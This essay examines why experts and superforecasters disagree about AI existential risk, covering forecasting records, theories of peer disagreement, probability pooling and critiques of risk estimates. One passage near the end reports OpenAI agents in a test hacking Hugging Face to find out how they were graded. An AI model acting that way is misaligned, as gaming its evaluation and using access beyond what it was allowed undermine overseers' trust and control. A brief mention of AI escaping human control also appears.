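Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, reached a compatible result from quite different material. They used language models to break down the arguments about AI made by guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, including 209 conclusions about existential risk. The opposing sides disagreed mainly about what AI will be able to do and what that will cause, and seldom about current facts. Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both regard human extinction as unacceptable and broadly agree about today's technology, but differ on how fast AI's abilities will grow and whether people could recover from a failure. Podcast guests may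 leave out their real reasons, and the language models had to fill in unstated premises. Even so, the finding suggests that better information about present AI systems would leave much of the dispute unresolved.

### Who has forecast AI better?

Past accuracy may settle the disagreement if argument cannot. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares them with the forecasts. Both groups underestimated how fast AI would progress, the superforecasters by more. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

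| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

In 2022 the superforecasters expected the Olympiad gold in 2035 and the experts expected it in 2030. These are clear misses, but they are not independent. The same advance in language models drove all four results, so a forecaster who misjudged that advance was likely to get them all wrong.

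Over all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be chance. Expecting rapid technical progress helped the experts on AI but hurt them on climate technology. They forecast that machines would be capturing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and superforecasters forecast 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

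Both groups did far better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters could not beat two simple formulas, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue. Many of the questions favoured such formulas because they were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly.

The Forecasting Research Institute also checked whether forecasters who were more accurate on short-term questions gave higher or lower estimates of the long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero, so the tournament's short-term scores are almost no help in deciding whose extinction estimates to trust.

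More recent evidence on the pace of AI mostly points the same way. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had come closer, and the heads of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count the companies passed that in July. Todd expected faster progress than most, but he had predicted a score of 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, and models had reached 94% by September.

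Forecasters have, on average, raised their estimates of AI's importance. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel asked its members in mid-2025, and again in April and May 2026, how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale of technologies. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the average expert's rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the average superforecaster's from 7.50 to 7.89. Most individuals changed their ratings by less than a level.

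The superforecasters on the panel now expect some milestones sooner than the experts do. Both groups see an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, meaning AI that outperforms nearly all professionals at almost all non-physical work for at most five times the cost. If that happens, the median superforecaster expects it in 2047 and the median expert in 2050. The superforecasters expect AI that completes eight-hour software tasks four times out of five to arrive in 2028, and the experts expect it in 2030.

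### From underestimating progress to underestimating risk

Superforecasters underestimated AI's progress. This implies that they also underestimate its danger only if their low estimates of danger depended on expecting slow progress, they have not already corrected the mistake, and no opposite mistake offsets it.

The panel's experts thought an AI catastrophe by 2100 was five times as likely with rapid progress as with slow. If a superforecaster who had been certain of slow progress became certain of rapid progress and accepted that ratio, their estimate would rise fivefold, nearly closing the 2022 gap between superforecasters and experts on catastrophe. The same correction would not close the gap in the adversarial collaboration, where the two groups finished about 170-fold apart. It would raise the sceptics' estimate from 0.12% to 0.6%, and the concerned group's 20% would still be 33 times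 that.

The sceptics' own answers suggest an even smaller correction for some kinds of progress. If an AI wrote and deployed better AI software without permission by 2030, their median estimate would only double, to about 0.2%. If AI could reliably write 10,000 lines of faultless code, their estimate would not change. They already expected very capable AI this century and thought humanity would probably survive it.

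The argument is stronger against the sceptics' timing. One sceptic said his view would be "substantially different" if the question were about the 22nd century or later, because he expected advanced AI to take a long time to arrive, go wrong and then kill everyone. If AI is developing much faster than he assumed, some of the danger he placed after 2100 belongs before it. The sceptics put the probability of the wider set of bad outcomes at 7.6% before 2100 and 30% over the whole thousand years. Moving all of that risk to before 2100 would bring them close to the concerned group's 35%. That is an upper limit, because some of the later risk comes from the nine extra centuries in which something could go wrong. Most of the later risk also concerns outcomes less final than extinction.

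The panel's superforecasters have already moved their timelines forward, so raising their current risk estimates to correct for the earlier error would count it twice. Although they now expect more from AI, most are not pessimistic about it. In the 2026 survey, 69.8% of superforecasters expected AI's effect on the United States over 20 years to be positive, compared with 57.5% of experts. Someone can expect a good outcome and still see a 5% chance of catastrophe, but these answers show that expecting AI to be more powerful is a separate judgement from expecting it to be more dangerous.

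Forecasters can also underestimate how well people will respond. Three of the concerned participants lowered their estimates in 2023 because governments and the public had reacted more strongly than they expected. This error raises risk estimates and could offset some or all of an error about the speed of AI.

The near-zero correlation between accuracy and risk estimates also counts against the inference, but only slightly. It covers all 38 questions, including those on hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons, so it could hide a link between forecasting AI well and fearing it more. The absence of a catastrophe so far doesn't vindicate the sceptics either, because the tournament's experts also thought one very unlikely before 2030.

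Superforecasters' record is therefore a good reason to distrust any low estimate that still rests on an expectation of slow progress, but not to adopt the concerned group's estimate instead. More of the tournament's questions will be answered in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists, to which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and experts 9%. A yes would be further evidence that the experts were better at predicting the speed of progress. The METR question bears more directly on danger because it concerns whether AI systems can escape human control, but even a yes would not settle whether they would use that ability to kill anyone.

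## What should a decision-maker believe when experts disagree?

Suppose a minister has two advisers. One puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.12% and the other puts it at 20%. These were the final medians of the sceptical and concerned groups in the 2023 adversarial collaboration. If the minister can't tell from the advisers' arguments or records who is right, the minister can pick one adviser, combine the two figures, or work with the whole range instead of a single figure.

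Philosophers have mostly studied the advisers' problem, which is how to respond on learning that an epistemic peer disagrees. An epistemic peer is someone whose evidence is as good as one's own and who is just as likely to judge it correctly. The minister's problem is different because he has no forecast of his own to defend. But the arguments about peers show what he would be assuming if he gave both advisers equal weight.

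### The case for meeting in the middle

Two friends at a restaurant separately work out each person's share of the bill in their heads. One gets $43 and the other gets $45. They have done this many times, and when they disagreed, they were right about equally often. Neither is tired or drunk tonight. Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, argues that each should now treat the two answers as roughly equally likely. Philosophers call this position conciliationism, the view that people should move a long way towards a peer's opinion when they learn that the peer disagrees.

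Before doing the sum, each friend would have said that if they disagreed, each was as likely as the other to be wrong. Each also knew that their own answer would feel right, so that feeling is no new reason to favour it. A friend who says "It's $43, so she must have made a mistake" is using the disputed sum to settle the dispute. Christensen therefore requires any reason for blaming the other person to be independent of the disputed reasoning.

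He argues for moving all the way to the midpoint between the two views, using a case about two doctors. One is 65% confident in diagnosis A and 35% confident in diagnosis B, and her colleague's figures are the reverse. If the colleague were slightly more reliable, a patient would want the first doctor to treat for B, which would require her to move more than halfway toward her colleague's view. It would be odd if she should move that far for a slightly more reliable colleague but hardly at all for an equally reliable one.

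Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, defends what he calls the equal weight view with an example about horse races. Suppose you and an equally good judge often disagree about which horse won, and each time you are 70% sure that you were right. After enough races, you would be almost certain that you were the better judge, even though you had checked your answers only against your own opinion. Elga thinks this is absurd and concludes that you should have been only 50% sure each time.

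Conciliationists think you can dismiss some answers outright. If the friend at the restaurant had said $450, more than the whole bill, Christensen would let you dismiss her answer because you have compared it with the total, a kind of check that almost never fails, and she evidently has not. Elga adds that you would have predicted beforehand that an answer you found absurd was probably wrong. But if she finds your answer equally absurd, and past disputes of that kind have gone either way, you are equals again. A sceptic who finds 20% ridiculous and a safety researcher who finds 0.12% ridiculous may be in this position.

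Conciliation can also mean that both people suspend judgement, which Feldman argues in *Deep Disagreement, Rational Resolutions, and Critical Thinking* can be a rational way to resolve a dispute. For forecasters, suspending judgement has to mean either adopting some number between their two estimates or giving no single number at all. It cannot mean retreating to 50% when neither of them thinks that figure is remotely plausible.

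### The evidence still counts

Suppose two people study the same evidence, which makes a hypothesis 20% likely. One reads it correctly and says 20%, while the other misreads it and says 80%. If both follow the equal weight view, they move to 50%. Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, objects that their new opinion depends only on what they thought before they met, and not on the evidence. He also gives a stranger case, in which the evidence supports 30% but the two people say 70% and 90%. The equal weight view implies that 80% is then the reasonable opinion.

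Kelly once defended a steadfast position, on which someone who has judged the evidence correctly need not become any less confident when others disagree. Christensen replied with the example of a diner who does a sum correctly but whose 17 companions, all expert calculators, agree on a different answer. Christensen argued that it would be grossly irrational for the diner to stay just as confident. Kelly now accepts something close to this. He thinks a mathematician who has found a valid proof should become less sure of it if every colleague she consults independently calls it unsound, but that the proof is still very strong evidence.

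Kelly's "total evidence view" counts both the first-order evidence and people's opinions of it. Opinions matter more when more people form them independently, and first-order evidence matters more when there is a lot of it. This also answers Elga's horse-race argument, because Kelly thinks only that the person who judged the evidence better may be entitled to change their view less, not that people should trust themselves whenever they disagree with a peer.

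The difficulty is that each forecaster believes he is the one who read the evidence correctly. Conciliationists also deny that compromise wipes out earlier mistakes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Christensen replies that someone who misreads the evidence and then compromises has handled one step well, but is still less rational than someone who got every step right.

Kelly's view seems to imply that how far each side should move depends on the quality of the AI evidence. If the evidence were like a proof, the side that had understood it could mostly keep its estimate. But the two sides disagree about which past cases resemble advanced AI and how far to trust long theoretical arguments, and even a forecaster who is right about such questions can hardly tell that they are. Both sides should therefore probably move further than they did. *Religious Disagreements and Epistemic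 Rationality* (2013) raises a related objection to Feldman, which is that people with different starting points will rarely agree on what the evidence is or how to weigh it, so they never fully share it.

### Keeping the two kinds of evidence apart

A climber checks her rope and anchor several times and correctly concludes that they are safe. She then learns that hypoxia may be impairing her reasoning. Most philosophers think she should become less confident that the anchor will hold. Lasonen-Aarnio (2013), in *Higher-order evidence and the limits of defeat*, argues that this common-sense verdict leads to a paradox.

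The climber followed a correct rule for reasoning about anchors. If evidence of a possible mistake can cancel that rule, she needs a second rule for when to cancel it. But she could also get evidence that she is misapplying the second rule, and would then need a third. Either the series never ends or it stops at a rule that no evidence of error can cancel. If one rule can be exempt in this way, it is unclear why the original rule could not be. Lasonen-Aarnio concludes that a belief can remain rational even when its holder has strong evidence that it is flawed. On this view, a forecaster who had read the evidence correctly could rationally keep her estimate while believing that she had probably misread it.

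The usual objection, pressed by the philosopher Sophie Horowitz, is that such a person could reason her way to absurd conclusions. If Aisha makes the same flight many times and may trust her fuel calculation each time, she can count every calculation as a success and conclude that thin air doesn't affect her. Lasonen-Aarnio concedes that people who ignore signs of their own error are unreasonable, because the habit will often lead them into mistakes, but she distinguishes being unreasonable from being irrational. A minister can accept this distinction and still not want advisers with that habit.

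No theory of disagreement has won general agreement, which is especially awkward for conciliationists. Weatherson (2013), in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*, points out that supporters of the equal weight view should, by their own standard, become less sure of it because some of their peers reject it. Christensen told the interview site 3:16 AM that disagreement had made him less confident in conciliationism, though he suspected not by as much as conciliationism requires. Elga responds by exempting the principle from disagreements about the principle itself.

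### Who counts as an equal?

Elga counts two people as peers on a question if, supposing they disagree about it, each is equally likely to be mistaken. Neither general intelligence nor accuracy on other subjects settles whether they are peers. The superforecasters' strength is their record, while the experts' is their knowledge of AI. The scores from the 2022 tournament are too little evidence to show whether one group is better at forecasting catastrophe or the two are equally good.

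Christensen requires that reasons for discounting an opinion not depend on the disputed arguments, and there are such reasons for both groups. In his example, one can discount a parent's belief that her child is the best violinist in the school without hearing the child play, because parents are known to be biased. AI safety tends to attract people who are already worried. Superforecasters earned their reputations on questions where the world usually carried on much as before, and a habit of expecting continuity could mislead them about something unprecedented. Nobody has measured either effect well enough to say which is larger.

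The forecasters may not regard each other as peers. Elga imagines two friends, Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion. They also disagree about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants, so Ann already thinks Beth has poor judgement on such matters. Elga thinks Ann may therefore give Beth's opinion on abortion less weight. Two forecasters could discount each other's estimates in the same way, because each thinks the other is wrong about many related questions, such as whether AI systems will seek power, how quickly robots will improve and whether people would notice trouble in time.

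This reasoning would be dangerous for the minister. If he trusts whichever adviser shares his hunches about robots and power-seeking, he will only become more confident in the opinion he already had.

### When a hundred opinions are worth two

Agreement among many people is stronger evidence if they reached their opinions separately. Suppose eleven people answer a yes-or-no question and each has a 70% chance of being right. If their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 92% of the time, but if ten of them copy the eleventh, the majority will be right only 70% of the time.

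Kelly borrows an example from the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who noticed that philosophers of his generation trained at Oxford mostly accepted a distinction between kinds of truth that those trained at Harvard mostly rejected. The students may have been good judges, but if a student believes something because her teacher does, her opinion adds no evidence beyond the teacher's.

Forecasters of AI risk also learn from one another. They read the same essays, attend the same meetings and, in the tournament, worked in teams. Because of this partial dependence, the average of a large group may be only as reliable as that of a few independent forecasters. If eleven forecasters' errors are equally large on average and each pair has a correlation of 0.5, their average is only as reliable as that of 11 / (1 + 10 × 0.5), or about 1.8, independent forecasters. With a hundred forecasters, the figure is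 just under 2. The 0.5 is only an illustration, because nobody knows the true correlation.

Giving each expert's estimate equal weight is therefore a poor way to combine the camps, because whoever chooses the panel would largely decide the result. If thirty members say 20% and ten say 0.12%, the average is 15%, but it would be 5% if the numbers of members were reversed.

### The minister's own problem

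Evidence that someone's judgement may be impaired matters most to that person. Aisha's altitude gives her a reason to doubt her fuel calculation, but it doesn't give an air traffic controller who reads the same gauges from the ground a reason to doubt his. Similarly, a government with able scientists can examine the evidence on AI for itself, and its conclusions should count alongside its advisers' opinions.

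A minister who cannot judge the evidence has to rely on the experts' opinions alone, and the main theories nearly agree on how to do that. Kelly accepts that someone who knows only what a group of equals think about a question should give their opinions equal weight. He disagrees with Elga about people who also have the evidence. So the minister doesn't have to settle much of the philosophical dispute, but he still has to decide whether his advisers are equals and how to turn their opinions into a forecast.

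Elga describes complete deference to an adviser as adopting her probability for an event H, written P′(H), as one's own. Someone who knows a fact X that she doesn't should instead adopt P′(H | X), the probability she would give H on learning X. Elga's example is a man who has secretly been seeding the clouds. If a forecaster gives a 5% chance of rain, he should ask what chance she would give if she knew about the seeding. Elga thinks complete deference is rarely sensible, since nobody should believe even an excellent forecaster who predicts a rain of eggplants. In any case, the minister can't defer completely to both advisers, because he can't adopt both 0.12% and 20%.

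But the minister knows what his government plans to do, and his advisers don't. Suppose the worried adviser thinks there is an even chance of strict regulation, and puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% with it and 30% without it. Her overall forecast is 20%, but the minister needs the other two figures to decide whether to regulate. If he uses 20% as the risk without regulation, he will think regulating reduces the risk by 10 percentage points, when her estimates imply 20.

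The minister also cannot suspend judgement in the way Feldman recommends. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a person can suspend judgement about a claim, but suspending judgement about whether to do something amounts to not doing it. As long as he waits for the experts to agree, there is no restriction.

### Two ways to average 0.12% and 20%

A pooling rule turns several people's probabilities into one. The plain average of 0.12% and 20% is 10.06%. Another common rule takes the geometric mean of the odds. A probability of 0.12% is odds of about 1 to 832, and 20% is odds of 1 to 4. The square root of 832 × 4 is about 57.7, so the combined odds are 1 to 57.7, or a probability of 1.7%. The plain average of the same forecasts is about six times as high.

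The plain average is correct if the minister thinks that exactly one adviser has read the evidence properly and has no idea which. His position is then like drawing a ball from one of two boxes, chosen by a coin toss. Each box holds 10,000 balls, of which 12 are black in one and 2,000 in the other, so his chance of drawing a black ball is 10.06%. He can also weight the average by how much he trusts each adviser. If he thinks the sceptic is nine times as likely to be right, the weighted average is 2.1%, still higher than the geometric mean with equal weights.

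The geometric mean makes more sense if both advisers are estimating the same thing and tend to miss by some multiple. Odds of 1 to 57.7 are about a fourteenth of the worried adviser's odds and about fourteen times the sceptic's, so this rule treats the two as having missed by equal factors in opposite directions.

The geometric mean of the odds also gives the same answer whether new evidence arrives before or after pooling. Suppose both advisers agree that a test result is four times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. After seeing it, the sceptic moves to 0.48% and the worried adviser to 50%. The geometric mean is then 6.5%, and it would be the same if the minister had pooled their estimates before applying the result. The plain average of the updated estimates is 25.2%, but if he had averaged first and then applied the result to his 10.06%, he would have reached 30.9%.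 Defenders of the plain average can reply that the worried adviser expected this result more than the sceptic did, so the minister should now give her estimate more weight. If he does, the average is 30.9% in both orders.

Each rule gives one kind of extreme answer too much influence. If the sceptic had said 0.0012%, the plain average would have stayed at about 10%, but the geometric mean would have fallen tenfold to 0.17%. A single answer of zero makes the geometric mean zero, and seven people in the 2022 tournament gave that answer. If the sceptic and his colleague are trusted equally, the plain average can't fall below 10% while the colleague stays at 20%, whatever the sceptic says.

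*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry in an essay contest run by a charitable fund, shows how much a risk estimate can depend on how people's answers are summarized. It divides an AI catastrophe into six steps, all of which must happen, and reports a survey of 42 people interested in AI risk. Multiplying the average answers for the six steps gives 18.7%, and respondents who estimated the whole risk directly gave 23.2% on average. Yet the essay's best estimate is 1.6%, and it concludes that the true risk is more likely than not below 3%. Its figures are lower because a low value for any one step makes the product low, so most combinations of plausible answers imply a small risk.

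That finding helps show where the risk lies, but it doesn't make 1.6% the right number to act on. Suppose three boxes in four contain no black balls and the fourth contains only black balls. Most boxes are safe, but someone who draws from a random box still has a 25% chance of getting a black ball. Likewise, if the uncertainties about the six steps are independent, the plain average across all combinations is still about 19%. The lower figure would be a better guide only if there were reason to think the high answers were mistakes.

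For the minister, the plain average of his advisers' figures, weighted by how much he trusts each adviser, seems the better starting point. The figures seem to differ because the advisers reason in rival ways, more than because of measurement error, and he doesn't know which way is sound. But both could be wrong, and the true figure could lie between theirs or outside their range.

Neither rule works well when advisers have quite different evidence. Suppose two advisers both started with an estimate of 1%, and each then saw a different, independent warning sign that raised their estimate to 20%. Both rules give 20%, but someone who knew of both signs should estimate 86%. The two groups in the 2023 project probably shared most of their evidence after eight weeks of discussion, so this problem is smaller for them.

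### Disagreement is not a reason to expect safety

Disagreement among experts gives sceptics a reason to doubt their low estimates as well as giving worried forecasters a reason to doubt their high ones, so it does not justify dismissing the high estimates. If a sceptic at 0.12% thinks there is even a 5% chance that a forecaster at 20% is right, and takes the weighted average, his estimate rises to 1.1%, about nine times the original figure. A worried forecaster who gives the sceptic's estimate the same 5% weight moves only from 20% to 19%. The sceptic's estimate also rises if they use the geometric mean of the odds with the same weights, but only to 0.16%, while the worried forecaster's falls to 16%.

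Disagreement weakens the support each forecaster can claim for their figure. Learning something new cannot reduce the weight of evidence in Keynes's sense. But after meeting, each forecaster has reason to think that the available evidence fixes the answer much less firmly than they might have thought before, or that they have overlooked something. Jellema (2023), in *Reasonable Doubt, Robust Evidential Probability and the Unknown*, makes a similar connection in criminal law, where how sure one can be of having missed nothing relevant depends on higher-order evidence. A sceptic who raises their estimate from 0.12% to 1.1% may therefore be less sure of the risk's size than before.

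### Acting on a range

Because a pooled figure such as 10.06% hides all this, the minister might prefer an imprecise probability and say only that the risk is between 0.12% and 20%. He needn't think that every opinion in that range is equally reasonable. Christensen notes that the only correct response to thin evidence may be a range. But the right range need not run from one adviser's estimate to the other's. It should be wider if both have overlooked the same thing, and narrower if one has made a plain mistake.

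A minister who accepts a range of probabilities also needs a rule for acting on it. Suppose a restriction would remove the whole danger but do a known amount of harm, so that it is worthwhile if the risk is above some threshold. Under a worst-case rule, the minister judges each option by the probability in the range that makes it look worst, then chooses the option that does best on that test. Under a permissive rule, he may choose any option that would be best for at least one probability in the range. Under a best-guess rule, he picks one probability, perhaps by pooling the experts' estimates, and acts on that alone.

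| Decision threshold | Worst case | Permissive | Best guess of 10.1% | Best guess of 1.7% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Restrict | Restrict | Restrict | Restrict |
| 1% | Restrict | Either | Restrict | Restrict |
| 5% | Restrict | Either | Restrict | Don't restrict |
| 15% | Restrict | Either | Don't restrict | Don't restrict |
| 25% | Don't restrict | Don't restrict | Don't restrict | Don't restrict |

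The worst-case rule protects against the most serious error, but here it depends entirely on the highest estimate. If the minister hired a third adviser who said 99%, he would have to restrict in every row. The rule can also count against restrictions that carry uncertain dangers of their own. If powers to inspect private computers had between a 0% and a 25% chance of helping to bring about an equally terrible dictatorship, restricting would have a worse worst case than doing nothing.

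The permissive rule takes account of the advisers' disagreement, but it can allow a series of choices that makes no sense as a whole. Suppose the minister is offered two policies. The first gains 95 if there is a catastrophe and loses 5 if there isn't, so it is worthwhile if the risk is above 5%. The second loses 94 if there is a catastrophe and gains 6 if there isn't, so it is worthwhile if the risk is below 6%. Taking both would gain 1 whatever happens, but the rule lets him refuse both, the first because the risk might be 1% and the second because it might be 15%.

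Using a best guess avoids that inconsistency and always gives an answer. But it gives the same weight to a figure based on two conflicting opinions as to one based on thousands of observations, and with a 5% threshold, the answer depends on which average the minister chose.

When the permissive rule allows both options, the decision has to rest on something besides the probabilities, such as the burden of proof. If the state bears that burden and must show that the restriction is worthwhile at every probability in the range, it may restrict only in the table's top row. Under the worst-case rule, it would restrict in every row but the last.

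## Are such estimates too unreliable to justify coercion?

A minister who averages his advisers' estimates, or acts on the range between them, assumes that the estimates have some value as evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that estimates of AI existential risk have too little for a government to act on.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, object when a government uses forecasts of human extinction from AI to restrict people's freedom, for instance by forbidding developers to release AI models for anyone to download. They don't mind academics making such forecasts or companies planning around them. If they predicted an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, they write, people would ask for the evidence. They think people should ask the same of anyone who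 forecasts extinction from AI.

### Past cases, models and records

One way to justify such an estimate is to point to similar past events, which statisticians call a reference class. Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, and a different choice of drivers might change the estimate by 20%. The choice is harder in politics. In 2015, someone wondering whether Greece would leave the euro could have looked at failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced changes of currency. For extinction from AI, people have suggested the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which are the main uncertainties.

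A reliable model can make up for a lack of past cases. No asteroid has wiped out humanity, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can estimate from them how often large ones occur. Data from nuclear weapons tests help them work out how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. Nobody has a comparable model for AI, where the outcome depends on future inventions and on how governments respond. Some researchers have estimated how much computing a human-level AI would need by assuming it needs about as much as a human brain. Even if they are right, their estimate doesn't show whether people could control such an AI.

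Even abundant data may not make an estimate of extinction risk reliable. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal uses a catalogue of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks whose death tolls follow a clear mathematical curve. Extending the curve to the whole human population gives a 3 in a billion chance of extinction from a terrorist attack in the next 50 years. But the death tolls of the known attacks span only three powers of ten, and the extension adds seven more. A slight bend in the curve could make the estimated probability a thousand times smaller.

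The remaining option is to trust forecasters who have good records. Scores in the 2022 tournament barely helped to show whose long-term estimates to trust, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that ordinary records never could. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. The two answer separate sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%. To be 95% sure that the better forecaster would score higher, it would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

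The numbers are so large partly because most of those questions are about events that aren't rare. Suppose both forecasters instead answer the same thousand questions about events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1%. The second forecaster will expect ten of the events to happen, and only about five will. A test like that is feasible for some kinds of event, but for an AI catastrophe the main obstacle is again the lack of a reference class. Nobody has a thousand past events that resemble one, and skill at forecasting rare storms or bankruptcies might not carry over.

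Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. They think that naming a high figure has become a way to show commitment in parts of the AI safety community. They set aside the reasons why forecasters might guess too low, because they place the burden of proof on people who want to restrict freedom. They do so because they believe a state owes its citizens reasons they can examine. They write that it should not limit people's freedom because of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject".

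### How their position has developed

The two repeated the argument in 2025, in the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They called catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system causes a disaster by acting against its developer's or user's intent, a "speculative" risk, because research might still show that the true risk is zero. They compared it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032 before further measurements resolved the uncertainty. They therefore wanted governments to fund research on AI risks and monitor how people use AI.

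The Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026) describes a sliding scale. The paper calls a measure more extraordinary if it restricts people before anyone has demonstrated harm, burdens people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. The more of these features a measure has, the stronger its justification must be. The paper accepts that precaution is sometimes warranted.

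During a test, hundreds of OpenAI's agents got access to the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how they were being graded. After this incident, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) admitted in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions and had underestimated how quickly AI could improve in fields such as cybersecurity. They now wanted the law to make companies liable for what their agents do. Liability is coercive, but their case for it rests on incidents that anyone can investigate and does not depend on an estimate of the chance of extinction.

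In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* a research organisation whose work will include measuring progress towards AI that improves itself. They still want society's ability to withstand and recover from harm to be central to managing AI's risks.

### Can a government avoid the judgement by refusing the number?

Defenders of forecasting reply that it is harder to hold people to vague words than to numbers. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, once called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of an AI catastrophe at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor cite this as a sign that numbers confuse people, but they add that 15% is about a thousand times higher than any figure they would call optimistic. Without her number, nobody would have known how much her idea of optimism differed from theirs.

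When forecasters give numbers, outsiders can also see how their judgement changes. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the combined estimate that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 was 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, thirteen days before the invasion. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts like this one, and forecasts of AI milestones, because people can soon check them. Outsiders can also see an extinction forecast change, but nobody can check whether the changes made it more accurate.

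A minister who refuses to name a probability of catastrophe leaves AI unrestricted, just as he would by suspending judgement. If a restriction is worthwhile when the risk is above 1%, he is acting as if he thought the risk was lower, unless he has some other reason not to restrict AI, such as the burden of proof. Naming his estimate would at least let people challenge it.

A made-up number may be very inaccurate. Someone who knows nothing about Tanzania can still tell that its population is between ten thousand and several billion, but as titotal points out, an extinction estimate has no such natural limits. People can also go wrong by trying to be modest. In titotal's example, Ed knows little about volcanoes and thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% sure that the Yellowstone supervolcano won't erupt in the next 50 years, so he says 5%. The scientific estimate is about one in 14,000, roughly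 700 times lower.

Uncertainty also weakens the case for being sure that restrictions are unnecessary. In a 2024 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that restricting AI development was unnecessary and likely to increase the risk of extinction. A reader pointed out in a comment that this is itself a forecast about something unprecedented. Narayanan and Kapoor wanted policies that would do good even if the risk were negligible, and the reader asked why policies shouldn't also have to do good if the risk were high.

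They have since supported the forecast by arguing that limiting powerful AI to a few companies would let a single flaw affect many products and would shut most researchers out of safety work. Others dispute their wider picture of AI. For example, the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects their claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can keep it safe by controlling it without aligning it. Their position is stronger if they say only that nobody has justified the restrictions. That claim would explain why the state may not act yet, but it wouldn't show that waiting is safe. *Radical Optionality*, an essay on governing AI, similarly argues that uncertainty makes delay tempting even though delay has its own risks.

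### Belief and plausibility

Asking experts for a single probability may be part of the problem. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) recommends also asking how strong the evidence is that a catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

Suppose a woman has seen three sides of a six-sided die. One has a star and two are blank. Her Belief in rolling a star, in Lohn's technical sense, is 1/6, because she has seen a star on one of the six sides. The Plausibility of a star is 4/6, because only two sides are known to be blank. The gap between the two figures represents her ignorance of the other three sides. If someone asked her for a probability, she might say 1/3, because one of the three sides she has seen has a star. Nobody could tell from that answer alone that she had seen only half the die.

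A single probability can hide how much evidence AI forecasters think they have. At the start of the 2023 adversarial collaboration, the sceptics' median probability of catastrophe was 0.1% and the concerned group's was 25%. Lohn shows that both groups could have had a Belief in catastrophe of only 0.05%. He calculates probability by dividing Belief by the total evidence for and against. The sceptics would reach 0.1% if they had 49.95% against catastrophe. The concerned group would reach 25% if they had only 0.15% against it and were ignorant about the rest. The groups would then disagree only about the evidence for safety. From their stated arguments, however, Lohn thinks they probably also disagreed about the evidence for danger.

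Lohn combines two experts' estimates by multiplying their figures. Suppose expert A assigns 15% to a catastrophe and 85% to safety, while expert B assigns 20% to a catastrophe and 80% to safety.

| | B: catastrophe (0.20) | B: no catastrophe (0.80) |
|---|---|---|
| A: catastrophe (0.15) | 0.03 (agree) | 0.12 (conflict) |
| A: no catastrophe (0.85) | 0.17 (conflict) | 0.68 (agree) |

The conflict totals 29%. Yager's rule counts it as ignorance, so Belief in catastrophe is 3% and Plausibility is 3% + 29%, or 32%. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and rescales the rest, so Belief and Plausibility are both 0.03 / 0.71, or 4.2%.

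Now suppose the experts meant that they had no evidence of safety and didn't know how to assign the other 85% and 80%. Either rule then gives a Belief of 1 − (0.85 × 0.80), or 32%, and a Plausibility of 100%. The minister hears "15%" and "20%" in both cases, but the combined Belief is about ten times as high if the experts were admitting ignorance.

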